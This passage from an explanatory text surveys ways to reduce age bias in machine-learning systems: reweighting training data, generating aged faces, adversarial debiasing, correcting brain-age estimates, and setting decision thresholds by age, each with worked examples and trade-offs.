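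Speech models can be fine-tuned on recordings of older people, such as the collection from Chinese speakers aged 75 and over. Developers would still have to test the fine-tuned model on younger voices, because a model can get worse at its original task while it learns a new one.

### Resampling and reweighting

Developers who can't get more data can rebalance what they have by dropping examples of common groups, repeating examples of rare ones, or giving each example a weight. *Discriminative Sparse Neighbor Approximation* (2016) notes that dropping examples can discard valuable information and repeating them can add noise. Weighting often works better, but developers have to choose the weights, often without knowing how serious each error is.

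With weights, training minimises

weighted error = sum of [w × J(f(x), y)] / sum of w

where J is the penalty for a wrong answer, as before. One natural choice for w is a group's share of the people who will use the system divided by its share of the data. In the earlier example based on the CACD celebrity photographs, people over 60 were 1.78 per cent of the data but 20 per cent of users. Each of their pictures would get a weight of about 11.2, and every other picture 0.81. Halving the older group's error from 30 to 15 per cent would then lower the weighted error by 3 points, while cutting everyone else's from 5 to 4.7 per cent would lower it by only 0.24. Without weights, training favoured the second improvement.

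The price is that training depends heavily on a few pictures. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

For 1,000 pictures, 18 of them of people over 60, these weights give an effective sample size of about 350, meaning the weighted error is only as precise as an average over 350 equally weighted pictures. Any mislabelled picture among the 18 also distorts the weighted error 11 times as much as it would without the weights.

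Reweighting can also make a simple model worse for the majority. For example, a voice assistant that could learn only one length of silence to wait for before responding would wait one second if both age groups had equal weight. That would still interrupt many older speakers, who need a second and a half, and it would make younger speakers wait twice as long as necessary.

In *Investigating systematic bias in brain age estimation*, Liang, Zhang and Niu (2019) studied models that estimate age from brain scans. Doctors hope to use the difference between estimated and true age as a sign of disease. The models overestimated the ages of young people and underestimated those of old people. Chu and colleagues report that Liang's team balanced the data across five-year age intervals, which reduced it from 2,026 people to 782. The mean absolute error rose from 6.77 to 8.02 years, and the correlation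 between age and the error (estimated minus true age) stayed at −0.52.

The larger average error is partly expected, because the balanced data had fewer scans to learn from and a larger share of people at the extremes of age, where errors are largest. The unchanged correlation suggests that the mix of ages was not the main cause of the bias.

Reweighting has worked better when the makeup of the data caused the gap. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study in which Stanley and colleagues created brain images with a known artificial bias and found that simple reweighting effectively reduced it.

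### Generating synthetic examples

If photographs of older people are scarce, software can make younger faces look older. Georgopoulos, Oldfield and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Facial Data Diversity with Style-based Face Aging*, trained two neural networks against each other. A generator alters a face, and a discriminator tries to tell altered faces from real ones of the intended age group. To age a 25-year-old, the generator also uses a real photograph of an older person. At each layer of the network, it adjusts the young face's features to have the same average and spread as the older face's:

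new feature = older face's spread × (feature − young face's average) / young face's spread + older face's average

The generator copies wrinkles or white hair from an older face onto a young one. Some terms in the training objective penalise changes that make the person unrecognisable. One young face can produce several different old ones, depending on which older face the generator copies from.

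The researchers used four age groups, the oldest covering everyone over 50. To check the results, they used separate software to estimate the ages of the generated faces. The table shows the average estimate for faces that were supposed to be over 50.

| | MORPH | CACD |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Georgopoulos and colleagues | 56.6 | 56.1 |
| CAAE, an earlier method | 42.0 | 43.3 |
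| IPCGAN, an earlier method | 50.9 | 40.8 |

The new method clearly beat the earlier ones, whose "old" faces often looked about 40. But its old faces looked about 56, so they would do little to help a system that fails on 80-year-olds. The generator could in principle use a much older face as its target, and the researchers used older targets to further age some of the faces over 50. But this requires photographs of very old people, which most collections lack.

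The researchers also measured how evenly the augmented collections covered the four groups. One of their measures, the Simpson index, is

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

where each p is a group's share. It equals 4 if the groups are the same size and 1 if everyone is in one group. For MORPH it rose from 2.89 to 3.81. Chu and colleagues conclude that the method effectively reduced representation bias, but they warn that merging everyone over 50 may increase aggregation bias. The experiments measured the pictures and not the performance of a face recogniser trained on them, so they don't show that the method would reduce errors for anyone.

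Simpler alterations to training data only add variety to the existing examples. Smith and Ricanek randomly cropped and tinted photographs to train software that estimates age, and the mean absolute error fell from 4.62 to 4.21 years. The final error was 4.13 years for men and 4.90 for women. However, cropping a photograph of a 60-year-old does not show the model what 80-year-olds look like. Similarly, slowing down a young speaker's recording imitates the pace of some older speech but not a hoarse or shaky voice.

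Newer image generators can produce medical images. In a 2024 study by Ktena and colleagues, cited by Raumanns and colleagues, synthetic images made models fairer on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. But a generator trained on few older patients may still depict them inaccurately, so developers should test the finished model on images of real older patients.

### Changing the training objective

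Developers can also change the training objective, for example by making it stricter for rare ages. *Progressive Margin Loss for Long Tailed Age Classification* (Deng, 2021) uses margins, which require the score for the right age to beat the scores for wrong ages by a minimum amount. With few training samples, this method's mean absolute error was 1.56 years lower than an earlier benchmark result.

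Adversarial training tries to stop a model from using age at all. Khan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Digital Ageism in Skin Lesion Detection with Adversarial Learning*, applied it to software that tells cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, Z.
2. A classifier uses Z to predict whether the lesion is cancerous.
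3. An adversary uses Z to guess the patient's age.
4. Training changes the encoder to help the classifier and hinder the adversary.

Most earlier work of this kind protected attributes with two categories, such as sex. Khan and colleagues wanted to keep age in years, so they penalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about age:

I(Z; age) = H(age) − H(age | Z)

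H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If Z reveals nothing about age, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. The full objective is

total loss = α × classification error + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversarial loss

The reconstruction term keeps enough detail in Z to redraw the picture, and the adversarial loss contains the penalty on age information. A larger γ removes more of that information but may reduce accuracy. The researchers report a mutual information score of 1.89 and an AUROC of 0.942, meaning the model ranked a cancerous lesion above a harmless one about 94 per cent of the time. The model outperformed the others they compared it with.

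Low mutual information with age is different from equal performance across age groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of lesions from older and younger patients, and that 30 per cent of the older patients' lesions are cancerous, compared with 5 per cent of the younger patients'. A perfect detector would serve both groups equally well, yet guessing that a patient is older whenever it detects cancer would be right 86 per cent of the time. Removing all information about age from its output would force it to make mistakes. A penalty on age information therefore makes most sense when a model is using age as a shortcut, and developers also need to check how many cancers the model misses at each age.

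In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, Raumanns and colleagues compared an ordinary model, a model that also had to predict the patient's age, and an adversarial model that was penalised for features correlated with age. All three performed similarly and got worse as patients' age increased. For sex, the two alternatives narrowed or removed the gap when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but did little when the data were mostly male.

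The researchers suspect that wrinkles and uneven pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin. This would help explain why the adversarial model failed to close the age gap, since making a model ignore age does not help it detect hidden signs.

Adversarial methods are still improving. *LesionTABE* (2026) combines adversarial training with features from a large model already trained on skin images. It improved fairness measures by more than 25 per cent over a standard network and was also more accurate. However, the test measured fairness across skin tones, so it doesn't show that the method would close an age gap.

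### Why balanced data did not cure brain-age models

The bias that Liang and colleagues could not remove by balancing is regression toward the mean, the same pull toward the average as in the earlier face-software example. Deriving it shows why balancing does not remove it.

Suppose each scan gives a reading equal to the person's true age plus a random error. Ages average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and the random error has a standard deviation of 10. The model can trust the reading completely or pull it towards 50:

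estimate = 50 + b × (reading − 50)

The average squared error is then

(1 − b)² × 20² + b² × 10²

The first term is the error from pulling people towards the average, and the second is the random error that remains. With b = 1, the model trusts the reading and the total is 100. The total is smallest when

b = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

which gives 80. Training therefore chooses 0.8. The average estimate for 80-year-olds becomes 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74, six years too young, and for 20-year-olds it becomes 26.

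This is sensible for the group as a whole. A reading of 80 is more likely to come from a younger person with an old-looking brain than from an older person with a young-looking one, because more people are under 80 than over.

Balancing the data by age changes the bias only slightly. With equal numbers of people at every age from 6 to 89, the standard deviation of age would be 24 years and b, the slope of estimated age against true age, would be 0.85. The average estimate for 80-year-olds would still be about 75. The bias disappears only if age can be determined exactly from the scan.

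Liang and colleagues found the bias with several methods, including a deep neural network. The bias also appears in data with no older people. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, which studied people aged 7 to 20, the average estimate for 20-year-olds works out at 18.6. The model underestimated their age because they were the oldest people in the data.

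Chu and colleagues classify the problem as algorithmic bias. This is reasonable in the sense that the data do not cause the problem, but switching to another algorithm won't help if that algorithm also minimises average error from imperfect information.

### Correcting the outputs

Since the bias follows a pattern, developers can measure it and reverse it. They take people of known age and fit a straight line:

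average estimate = α × true age + β

In the example above, α is 0.8 and β is 10. Researchers use two corrections based on this line. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* uses division:

corrected estimate = (estimate − β) / α

An estimate of 74 becomes (74 − 10) / 0.8 = 80. The other correction, which de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, examined, adds back the average error at the person's true age:

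corrected estimate = estimate + true age − (α × true age + β)

For an 80-year-old, this adds 80 − 74 = 6 years. Both remove the bias but affect accuracy differently. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

| | Average estimate at 80 | Typical error | Needs the true age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74 | 8.9 years | No |
| Division | 80 | 10 years | No |
| Addition | 80 | 8 years | Yes |

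Division makes the typical error larger because it magnifies random errors along with real differences. Real data show the same trade-off. In *Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks*, which used scans from 675 adults, the mean absolute error was 5.11 years before correction. It rose to 8 years with an existing correction and fell to 2.36 with the paper's own, which subtracts an offset calculated for each person. The increase in error can be much smaller when the original model is accurate. A correction in *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis* almost eliminated the correlation between age and error in two models and raised their mean absolute errors by less than 0.1 years.

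Adding the correction makes estimates look more accurate only because it uses each person's actual age. A useless model that estimated 50 for everybody would have α = 0 and β = 50, and the correction would turn every estimate into the person's exact age. De Lange and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling the ages of up to three quarters of the people in UK Biobank data before training, and found that the worst models improved most after correction. Accuracy calculated after this correction is therefore a poor measure of the model.

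The right choice depends on whether the person's age is already known. A doctor checking whether a patient's brain looks old for its age knows the patient's age, so addition is acceptable. A shop's age-checking camera doesn't know the customer's age and would have to use division.

Neither correction can restore information that the model never captured. The Neurotechnology algorithm described earlier gave 90-year-olds an average estimate only about two years higher than it gave 75-year-olds, and dividing by such a shallow slope would multiply random errors about sevenfold. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* points out that the bias cannot be estimated reliably from one patient or a very small group, so the correction also requires a large separate sample. If that sample has few people over 85, the correction will be very unreliable for them.

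Chu and colleagues describe a study in which Clapés and colleagues fitted a curve, instead of a straight line, to the errors of software that estimates age from faces, and used interpolation to fill in the rarest ages. The mean absolute error fell from 13.57 to 12.07 years. Chu and colleagues question whether improvements of this size matter in practice, and an error of 12 years is still too large for most uses.

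### Setting thresholds by age

When the output is a decision, a developer can leave the scores alone and use a different threshold at each age. If scores follow a bell curve, a simple formula is

threshold at a given age = average score at that age + k × standard deviation at that age

Setting k = 1.28 selects the top 10 per cent at every age. In the earlier hiring example, where older applicants averaged 0.3 standard deviations lower than younger ones, lowering the older applicants' cut-off by that amount would equalise the selection rates. The formula can use age in years, which avoids a sudden change at 50.

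Whether an employer loses anything by using a lower cut-off score for older applicants depends on why their scores are lower. If they are just as good as younger applicants and the software underrates them, the lower cut-off lets in people the software would have wrongly rejected. If the scores are right, the lower cut-off lets in weaker applicants. The employer can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

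Setting a separate decision threshold for each age group can equalise the false positive rate or the false negative rate, but usually not both. Suppose the average medical scores of sick and healthy people are two standard deviations apart among the young but only one apart among the old. If the thresholds are set so that the same share of sick people is missed in both groups, a larger share of healthy people will usually be wrongly flagged among the old.

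| | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 16% | 16% |
| Older patients, same threshold | 50% | 16% |
| Older patients, lower threshold | 16% | 50% |

No threshold gives older patients the same results as younger patients on both measures. The hospital could make the groups equal by ignoring the score for some younger patients, but that would harm those patients without helping older ones. Closing the gap without this harm would require a better model.

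The trade-off is similar in face matching. In the earlier example, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation for older people would remove their extra false matches. But if genuine pairs of older faces score on average six standard deviations above pairs of younger strangers, with the same spread, the software would fail to recognise 6.8 per cent of older people instead of 2.3 per cent. That increase might be acceptable for a bank that wants better security, but probably not for a phone that someone needs in an emergency.

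One objection to age-specific thresholds is that they are themselves age discrimination, since two people with the same score can get different decisions solely because of their age.

The best argument for using a different score threshold for each age group is that the same score can correspond to different risks. In the calibration example at the start, a score of 20 per cent corresponded to a true risk of 19 per cent for younger people and 30 per cent for older people. If a hospital wants to treat everyone whose true risk is above 25 per cent, it has to treat the older people with that score and not the younger ones. Applying the same risk threshold to everyone therefore requires two score thresholds. A single score threshold would deny older people treatment that younger people at the same risk receive.

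This reply fails when the scores are already calibrated at every age, as in the earlier hospital example, because setting different thresholds by age then means treating people with the same risk differently.

The American rules on hiring and credit described earlier are more tolerant of thresholds that favour older people than of those that disadvantage them, while an employer in the EU would have to justify a difference in either direction.

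Some systems can avoid age gaps in performance by measuring the relevant trait directly. A voice assistant could learn how long each user pauses and adjust its waiting time to match. It would not need to know anyone's age, and it would also stop interrupting younger people who speak slowly. This works only after the assistant has heard enough of someone's speech, so a new user would still depend on the default waiting time.
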